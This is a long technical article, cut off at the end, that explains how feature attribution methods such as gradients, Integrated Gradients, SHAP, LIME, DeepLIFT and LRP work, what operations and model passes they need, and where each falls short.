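# Which operations feature attribution and explanation methods support, and where they fall short

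## What does an attribution method compute, and which operations does it use?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining the outputs of machine learning models. Given a trained model and one input, an attribution method returns a score for each feature of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word piece in a text, or a column in a table. Each score estimates how much that feature contributed to the output, and the list of scores is called the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image. An attribution could show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

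Occlusion, a simple early method from computer vision, covers a patch of the image with a grey square, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. Dozens of methods have followed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups them by technique: some change the input, some compute gradients, and some fit a linear model to the original model's behaviour. Researchers also use these techniques to score things other than features, such as training samples (training data attribution) or the neurons and layers inside the model.

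### The model, its passes and its gradient

Attribution methods treat a model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number f(x). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) uses the example of a bank's loan model. The input lists facts about an applicant, such as current debt, number of children and whether the applicant lives with parents, and the output is the amount the applicant may borrow. An attribution assigns one number to each of these facts. Many models return more than one number. An image classifier, for instance, gives a score to every label, so the user has to pick one score as the f(x) to explain.

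A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Forward passes alone can produce a crude attribution if we change each feature in turn, rerun the model, and record how much the output changes. This takes one extra pass per feature, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 extra passes if each pixel is a feature.

A backward pass runs from the output back to the input and computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a very small amount. One backward pass computes this for every feature. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the algorithms that compute gradients, reports that for a single output this takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much, regardless of the number of features. It also takes more memory, because the computer has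 to keep intermediate results from the forward pass.

Gradients are a natural basis for attribution because they play a role similar to the coefficients in a linear model. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the product w₁x₁ is exactly what the first feature adds to the output. In a deep network, the gradient is the nearest equivalent of the coefficient w₁, so Sundararajan and colleagues call gradient times feature value a reasonable starting point for an attribution. It is only a starting point because the gradient of a curved function describes the function only near x.

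### One output or the whole model, with or without access to the internals

Most attribution methods are local, meaning that they explain one output, while global methods describe a model's behaviour as a whole. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that a user can build a global picture by aggregating local results, for instance by averaging the scores for debt over a thousand loan applications. But if the scores keep their signs, a feature that raises the output for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half can have an average score near zero.

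Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) distinguishes model-specific methods, which work for one family of models, from model-agnostic ones, which work for any model because they use only its outputs. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lists more detailed requirements in its *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. Feature ablation, which replaces features with a baseline value, needs only forward passes and works on any model. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a differentiable model and backward passes. Guided backpropagation makes sense only for networks with ReLUs, because it alters the gradient at those components. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface that returns only outputs is limited to methods that need only forward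 passes.

### Completeness

Most attribution methods compare the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. An attribution with scores φ₁, …, φ_d is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose the loan model offers an applicant 20,000 euros and the baseline 12,000. Scores that satisfy completeness must add up to the difference of 8,000, for example 7,000 for low debt, 2,000 for living with parents and −1,000 for having children. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when the model's numeric output matters and not just its top label, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

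The same property has several names. Game theorists call it efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP method, call it local accuracy. They define a whole class of "additive" methods by the form of the explanation, which is itself a small linear model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output with every feature absent. Setting every z to 1 should give f(x).

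Completeness is a weak constraint, though. Infinitely many lists of scores add up correctly, including one that gives 8,000 to the debt and zero to everything else. Completeness also does not turn the scores into predictions about the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, warn against confusing attribution with causal analysis. They explain that the scores are relative to a chosen reference and have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt may have less in savings afterwards, and a score for debt does not take that into account.

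### The Shapley value

To single out one list of scores, a method needs a further rule for dividing the total. The best-known rule comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. In attribution the features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. (What "absent" should mean for the others is a choice in its own right.) The Shapley value of feature i is

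φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first bracket is a probability: if all d features arrive in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So the Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds, taken over all orders of arrival.

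Two features are enough to see it work. Let v(none) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 4 and v(both) = 10.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 2, then 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The scores are 4 and 6, which add up to 10, as completeness requires. Alone, the features contribute only 2 and 4. The remaining 4 is an interaction that appears only when both features are present, and the averaging splits it evenly between them.

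The argument for using this rule rather than another is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one division satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each. Lundberg and Lee adapted a related theorem to models, using three conditions. They stated that the equal-scores condition, called symmetry, was redundant because another of their conditions implied it. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample to that claim and a full proof of the theorem with symmetry restored as a fourth condition. The correction doesn't change the formula, but the three-condition version often appears in the SHAP literature.

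A larger limitation is that the theorem takes v as given. Two people who define "absent" differently have different functions v, and both of their answers are correct under the theorem.

The exact Shapley formula needs v for every set of features. With d features there are 2^d sets, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, so nearly all Shapley scores that people use for larger inputs are either estimated from a limited number of samples or computed with a shortcut for one type of model.

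### Forward, backward and fitting functions

Surveys have proposed many ways of sorting explanation methods, and they do not agree with one another. Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies. Six methods appeared in more than one of them, and the taxonomies classified four of those six differently. Søgaard's alternative is to look at what a method consists of, and it needs only three kinds of function:

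- A forward function runs the model on some inputs, possibly after altering them or deleting something, and returns the values at each layer up to the output.
- A backward function runs from the output towards the input and returns gradients or similar quantities.
- An inductive function, or fitting function, returns new parameters, which it finds by minimising an error over the model and a set of samples. An example is a small classifier that someone trains to read a grammatical property off a language model's internal values.

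Occlusion uses only forward functions, while a plain gradient also needs a backward function. LIME (2016) runs the model forward on many altered copies of one input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

LIME also reveals an inconsistency in the scheme. Søgaard calls a method global if it contains a fitting function and local otherwise, and lists linear approximation as a fitting function, yet classes LIME as local. This could be defended on the grounds that LIME fits its linear model to copies of a single input, whereas the methods Søgaard has in mind as global need a representative set of samples. That distinction is fair, but it means the label depends on the data used for fitting rather than on whether the method contains a fitting function. The three functions are a good inventory of a method's parts, but it is better to use "local"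 and "global" in their ordinary sense, for explanations of one output and of the whole model.

The inventory does help determine which methods can be unfaithful to the model. Søgaard argues that only methods with a fitting step can be, because the others read off a quantity that users may misinterpret but that cannot be wrong about the model. This seems right for a gradient, which is a property of the model whether or not it answers the user's question. LIME and the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression can be unfaithful, because both include a fitting step and the fit can be poor.

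### The operations that separate the methods

The parts of a method determine what its user can do with it, or has to choose. Five such operations separate the methods.

Some attribution methods use repeated passes, meaning they run the model more than once for a single attribution. Captum lists one forward and one backward pass per sample for the plain gradient, and one forward pass per feature for ablation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at a user-chosen number of steps between a baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 calls to the model.

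Choosing a baseline is also an operation. Some methods replace the single baseline with background data, a set of samples that together represent absence. The plain gradient needs neither. In other methods, the comparison may be hidden. Feature permutation, for example, shuffles a feature's values among samples. According to Captum's matrix, it requires no baseline, but the software treats the shuffled values as baselines internally.

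Joint scoring gives a number to a pair or larger group of features. Ordinary Shapley values score only individual features, even though computing them involves every group. In the example above, the scores were 4 and 6. A model with v(1) = 4, v(2) = 6 and v(both) = 10 has no interaction but gets the same scores, so Shapley values can't distinguish the two models, while a joint score for the pair would.

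Some methods relate one sample to another. Training data attribution is the clearest case. For example, its scores might show which past loan applications most affected the model's decision on a new one. Methods that use background data also bring other samples into the computation, but they score the features of a single input, so using background data doesn't count as an operation of this kind.

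An uncertainty estimate describes how much a score could vary. A method that uses random draws gives slightly different scores on each run, and retraining the model with another random seed can also change the scores (retraining variation). An estimate that covers variation from the draws does not necessarily cover retraining variation. Captum's matrix has columns for passes and baselines but none for uncertainty or for relations between samples.

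Many users find these choices hard. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining trained models. Feature attribution was the most common class, used by 70.6% (24 people), who named 16 different techniques. Asked about difficulties with explanation methods in general, 26.5% said it was unclear how to choose the parameters, 23.5% had not known which method to choose, and 44.1% had not known how to check the quality of the result. The sample is small and mostly from universities, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. Parameters can be hard to choose because their purpose is unclear. LIME, for example, requires users to define a neighbourhood around the input, but as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, it is not explicit which aspect of the explanation that setting should control. Respondents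 more often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

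## What can one pass through the model show?

The fastest attribution methods for neural networks need about one forward and one backward pass, which makes them practical for images and long texts. Some pass the ordinary gradient, or an altered version of it, back through the network, while others pass back the output itself, dividing it up layer by layer.

### The gradient, and gradient times input

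The plain gradient method uses the gradient itself as the score:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A score of 3 means that a tiny increase in feature i raises the output by about three times as much. For images, people usually drop the sign and display the absolute values as a picture, called a saliency map. The score measures sensitivity. In the loan example, the gradient for debt shows how the offer would respond to one more euro of debt, not how much the existing debt has lowered the offer.

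Gradient times input tries to measure contribution by including the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ from a first-order Taylor approximation, f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores therefore add up to roughly f(x) − f(0), and each one estimates what its feature adds compared with a value of zero, assuming the model is linear between x and 0. The estimate also depends on where the feature's scale puts zero. A temperature of 0 °C gets a score of zero, but the same temperature written as 32 °F generally does not.

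The linear assumption fails when the function flattens out, a problem called saturation. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where max(0, z) is the ReLU, a standard non-linear component of neural networks. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give the feature a score of 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The gradient correctly shows that small changes at x = 2 don't affect the output, but it can't explain how the output got to 1. Integrated Gradients fixes this but needs more passes through the model.

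Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Nielsen and colleagues call this noise the major challenge with saliency maps, which can give high scores to irrelevant pixels. Koenen and Wright trace it to the networks' strong non-linearity, which makes the gradient fluctuate or change abruptly. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a method for finding the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour, says the problem is worst in very large models.

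### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and g the gradient that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass.

- Ordinary backward pass: g continues if z > 0, and otherwise becomes 0.
- Guided backpropagation: g continues if z > 0 and g > 0, and otherwise becomes 0.

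The extra condition removes every signal that would lower the output. The remaining signal often looks sharp, but a score means only that some signal reached the feature through paths where nothing negative arrived at a ReLU. It no longer measures how the output responds to the feature.

Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by working at a coarser level. It applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Write Aᵏ(p) for the value of map k at position p, and Z for the number of positions. As Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explain, Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient over each map, and uses the averages as weights:

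αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(p)

score(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(p))

A high score means that the patterns at that position raise the model's output for the chosen label, on average over the whole image. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. A 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 pixel image has only one score for each 32 by 32 pixel block, so the smooth heatmap that users see is interpolated. The scores also don't satisfy completeness. Sarpong and Commey add that the averaging can make the map unfaithful to the prediction. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position.

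Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation scores, to combine a focus on one label with fine detail.

### The model-randomisation test

Sharp pictures made these methods popular, but a simple test cast doubt on some of them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so a method that helps debug the network must give different scores when the weights change. They replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the attributions before and after. They did this both by randomising layer after layer until nothing learned was left and by randomising a single layer while keeping the rest. They also compared attributions for a normally trained model with those for a model trained on shuffled labels.

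*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the measures of similarity: the rank correlation of the scores, an index of structural similarity between images, and the correlation between histograms of the maps' gradients. It names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps changed a great deal, while guided backpropagation produced a similar map even after the whole network was randomised. It describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors, which would outline the objects in a picture whatever the network had learned.

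How many other methods failed depends on how one compares the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) shows maps for a handwritten zero, and for most methods the maps from the properly trained model and the model trained on shuffled labels look much alike. In some cases, though, maps that looked the same differed on a numerical measure. For gradient times input, the maps look alike partly because any pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the model's weights, so the outline of the digit tends to appear in both.

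Later work questioned what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's map. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original test removed the signs from the scores, so it missed changes from positive to negative. It also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

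These criticisms seem right to me, but they don't justify using guided backpropagation as a general tool. When a method gives nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one, that picture is uninformative, even if the method does better on others. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since one that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would pass too.

### DeepLIFT

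DeepLIFT deals with saturation by replacing gradients with ratios of differences. It runs the model on the input and on a reference input, which plays the part of the baseline, and compares the two runs at every unit of the network. For a non-linear function σ whose input is z in the real run and z′ in the reference run, the Rescale rule defines a multiplier:

m = (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′)

For a linear step the multiplier is just the weight. Multipliers combine along a path by multiplication, as gradients do, and the score of feature i is its total multiplier times its difference from the reference:

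φᵢ = mᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

In the saturation example with x = 2 and reference 0, the ReLU's input 1 − x is −1 in the real run and 1 in the reference run, so its outputs are 0 and 1, respectively. DeepLIFT therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. The minus signs before x and before the ReLU cancel, so the total multiplier is also 0.5 and the score for x is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. DeepLIFT scores satisfy completeness, so each can be read as a share of the change from the reference output.

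Rescale still misses inputs that cancel each other. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and a reference of zero for both. The unit outputs 0 for both the input and the reference, so Rescale gives both features a score of 0. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of each before and after adding the other. Here x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 1.5. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of −1.5.

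### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output f(x) and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the features. The share that a unit receives is its relevance. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and input i contributes xᵢwᵢⱼ to the unit's total zⱼ, the simple rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

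A feature's final score is the part of the output that the chosen rule assigns to it. Scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, a unit with relevance 1 might have two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.98. The total is 0.02, so the inputs receive 3 / 0.02 = 150 and −2.98 / 0.02 = −149. These still add up to 1, but a minor unit now dominates the scores in the layer below. Koenen and Wright warn that such values can build up in deep models until they strain the computer's numerical precision.

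The usual remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator. Another remedy, the α-β-rule, divides the positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two results by α and β, which must add up to 1. The same unit gives very different scores under these rules:

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2.98 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 150 | −149 | 1 |
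| ε = 0.01 | 100 | −99.3 | 0.67 |
| ε = 1 | 2.94 | −2.92 | 0.02 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A larger ε reduces the scores but absorbs relevance, and at ε = 1 only 2% of it reaches the inputs. The last row uses the default α of Koenen and Wright's package, innsight, and gives a positive score to an input that lowered the unit's value. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies LRP to models that handle both images and text, still warns about instability from denominators close to zero.

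Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted inputs, absorb relevance as well. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the scores add up exactly to the output only if all biases are zero, and suggest setting them to zero to check one's code. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as complete, which is true only if these losses are ignored.

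In networks whose only non-linear components are ReLUs, the simple rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has the same saturation problem. In the example with x = 2, the feature gets a score of zero and the whole output is attributed to the constant 1 in the formula.

### A rule for every layer

Software can compute an ordinary gradient for any model built from differentiable operations, because it has their derivatives built in. DeepLIFT and LRP need a propagation rule for each type of layer, and libraries cover only some of them. Koenen and Wright's innsight library supports dense, convolutional, pooling and batch-normalisation layers, and common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It supports neither attention nor layer normalisation, so it can't apply these methods to a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

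A library that supports a method may implement only part of it. Captum implements DeepLIFT's Rescale rule but not RevealCancel. The innsight package has both, but if a batch-normalisation layer sits between a convolution and its activation function, it uses Rescale even when the user asked for RevealCancel. Libraries also differ in how they treat max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Two studies that report "DeepLIFT scores" may therefore have computed different things, so it helps to state the library and the rule.

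Two approaches reduce the programming work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that the differentiation software records during the forward pass. Because the rules apply to operations that many architectures share, such as addition and multiplication, the method doesn't need a separate implementation for each architecture. Arras and colleagues instead rewrite a few non-linear layers so that their outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient times input returns the LRP scores. For example, for a product a · b, the software computes half of the product normally and treats the other half as a constant. This halves the gradient, so each factor receives half the relevance. Their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox on BERT, an early transformer, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama 3 model.

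### Rules for transformers

Transformers are hard for LRP because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. In an attention layer, each word piece has a query, a key and a value vector. The layer compares queries with keys to get attention weights, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is AV, a weighted average of the values. Layer normalisation rescales each word piece's internal numbers using their own mean and spread. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that these dependencies break the conservation of relevance, and describes two kinds of repair.

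CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants, so relevance flows only through the values. This is simple, but it gives a word no credit for directing attention to another word. AttnLRP, from 2024, sends half of the relevance to the values and the other half through the attention weights and the softmax to the queries and keys.

Arras and colleagues compared the two on a task with a known answer. They took about 29,000 natural text samples in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the difference between the model's outputs for the two forms. The right explanation should point to the verb's subject. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted samples in which at least one of the two highest-scoring word pieces belonged to the subject.

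| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient (size only) | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama, so the methods that need the least compute can fail on models where a propagation rule works well. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. ALTI-Logit, which uses two forward passes and no backward pass, did best on GPT-2, scoring 86.7%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. The task covers just one grammatical relation, and a model could get the verb right by using other words.

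Both sets of rules leave out word order. Transformers receive each word's position as extra numbers, which they add to the word's vector or use to rotate the queries and keys. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that ignoring these numbers breaks conservation when the model adds them at the input, and they introduce rules that assign relevance to positions. They tested the rules by masking words in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the output, on a scale where higher is better. The new rules improved only slightly on AttnLRP, raising the result from 0.779 to 0.796 on a LLaMA 2 model that classifies film reviews. On LLaMA 3, the result rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. Surprisingly, position relevance alone reached 0.771 on the film reviews, almost as much as AttnLRP. However,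 the final scores add up only the positive relevance, so they no longer sum to the output even though the rules conserve relevance.

The scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for f = x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP's rule splits relevance equally at each multiplication. If the code computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, so a user has no reason to prefer either set of scores. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.79 between the scores from two orders of multiplication in a small attention network without a softmax, although both versions used the same weights. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as independent of implementation, but that claim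 does not extend to AttnLRP's rule for products.

You and colleagues also compared both kinds of rules with leave-one-out scores, which record how the output changes when one word is masked. With BERT, the average correlation on short film-review sentences was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews it was 0.26 and 0.25. Another test removed more and more words to measure how well the scores separate important words from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long reviews. Leave-one-out is itself an imperfect standard. In the example above, it gives each of the three features a score of 24, which adds up to three times the output. You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit during propagation, which might remove the dependence on the order of multiplication, but they did not build or test such a rule.

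## What do repeated passes add, and how many are enough?

A single gradient describes the model only near the input x. With repeated passes, a method can also use the model's behaviour elsewhere, by taking gradients at several points or by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The number of passes needed depends on the method, and only some methods let the user easily check whether they have run enough.

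### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points, each of which needs one forward and one backward pass.

The saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has a gradient of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so the plain gradient at x = 2 is 0. Half of the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 2 lies below 1, so the average gradient along the path is 0.5. The score is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

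The score is less accurate with few steps. A right-hand sum with three steps uses evenly spaced points that end at the input, here x = 2/3, 4/3 and 2. The gradient is 1 only at the first point, so the score is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. Five steps give 0.80 and 25 steps give 0.96.

The user can detect this error without knowing the right answer, because exact Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. Here the output rises by 1, so scores that add up to 0.67 leave a gap of 0.33. Checking takes at most one extra forward pass, at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%. In this example, the gap with m steps is 1/m when m is odd, so 21 steps bring it below 5%.

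Errors that cancel don't show up in the gap, though. Suppose a model computes f(x₁) − f(x₂), with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0, and the exact scores are 1 and −1. Three steps give 0.67 and −0.67, which add up to the correct total of 0 even though each score is off by a third. A large gap proves that there are too few steps, but a small one can also occur with too few. A safer check is to rerun the method with several times as many steps and see whether the individual scores change.

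### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad (2017) deals with the noise in gradients. It adds random noise εₖ to the input n times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)

Each copy needs one forward and one backward pass. The paper that introduced the method reports little visible improvement in the pictures beyond 50 copies.

In the saturation example, suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2.3% of the copies then fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1. The rest have a gradient of 0, so the expected score is 0.023. With 50 copies, about a third of runs have no copy below 1 and give a score of exactly 0.

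More copies would bring the score closer to 0.023, not to 1, because SmoothGrad estimates the average sensitivity near x, not the feature's contribution. Doubling the noise to 1 would raise the expected score to 0.16. Adding copies therefore only makes the estimate more precise, while changing the noise level changes the quantity being estimated.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion takes one forward pass for the full input and one more for each feature it hides. In the saturation example, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so two forward passes give a score of 1.

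For an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, occlusion takes 197 passes. Many users slide the grey square in smaller steps to get a finer map. Moving a 16-pixel square 8 pixels at a time gives 27 by 27 positions and takes 730 passes. Occlusion isn't random, so repeating a run gives the same scores. Extra passes help only if they change the size or position of the patches.

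LIME hides many features at once. For an image, it makes each altered copy by hiding a random set of patches, about half of them. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per patch, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

With 196 patches, LIME's linear model has 197 unknowns, counting the constant, so an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least 197 samples. LIME's software defaults to 1,000 samples for images and 5,000 for text and tables.

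Extra draws make the coefficients more stable but can't make the model linear. In the two-feature game from the first section, v(none) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 4 and v(both) = 10. If all four sets get the same weight, the best linear fit has coefficients 4 and 6 and a constant of −1. It predicts −1, 3, 5 and 9, so it is wrong by 1 on every set, even though the fit used all the possible data.

### Random orders and KernelSHAP

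The simplest estimate of Shapley values averages over a few random orders of adding the features instead of all possible orders. For each order, the method starts with every feature absent, adds them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. One order of d features takes d + 1 passes. All orders share the first and last passes, so ten orders of 196 patches take 10 × 195 + 2 = 1,952 passes.

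The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the two-feature game, a run that happens to draw only one of the two orders gives feature 1 a score of 2 or 6 instead of 4.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. As Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explain, the Shapley values are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits v over all sets S, if the coefficients must add up to v(all) − v(none) and each set has the weight

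μ(S) = 1 / C(d − 2, |S| − 1)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The empty set and the full set get no weight, because the constraint already covers them. For the two-feature game, this means minimising (2 − φ₁)² + (4 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 10. The solution is φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 6, the same Shapley values as before.

KernelSHAP fits this regression to a limited number of random sets. The shap library uses 2d + 2,048 sets by default, or 2,440 for 196 patches. If the user supplies background data, the library fills the absent patches from every background image, so each set takes one forward pass per background image. With 100 background images, one explanation takes 244,000 passes. The library warns users that it could be slow if they supply more than 100.

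For both of these estimators, the completeness gap does not measure the error, because the steps of any single order add up to the right total and KernelSHAP constrains its coefficients to add up to it too. To check whether there were enough draws, a user has to repeat the run with other random draws and compare the scores.

The table shows what each method needs for the 196-patch image at common settings.

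| Method | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps and a completeness check | 51 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion | separate patches | 197 | 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 0 |
| Random orders | 10 orders | 1,952 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | one baseline | about 2,440 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 background images | about 244,000 | 0 |
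| Exact Shapley values | every set of patches | about 10⁵⁹ | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also score every pixel with this number of passes, because each backward pass covers all features. Occlusion would need 50,177 passes to score each pixel separately. Methods that use only forward passes are practical here because grouping the pixels into patches reduces the number of features.

### Why TreeSHAP needs no repetition

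For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values from the tests and leaf values in the trees, without running the model on altered inputs.

Suppose one leaf of a tree adds 8,000 euros to a loan offer, and an applicant reaches it by passing a debt test and then an income test. When a feature is absent, TreeSHAP multiplies the leaf's value by the share of training samples that pass that feature's test. If half pass the debt test and a quarter of those pass the income test, the leaf contributes 8,000 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1,000 with both features absent, 2,000 with only debt present, 4,000 with only income present, and 8,000 with both. The Shapley values are 2,500 for debt and 4,500 for income, which add up to 7,000, the difference between having both features present and having neither.

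The shortcut works because the leaf's contribution is always a product with one factor per feature. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, describe how an integral can replace the sum over all sets for such products. Write c for the leaf's value, aⱼ for feature j's factor when it is present and bⱼ for its factor when it is absent. Then

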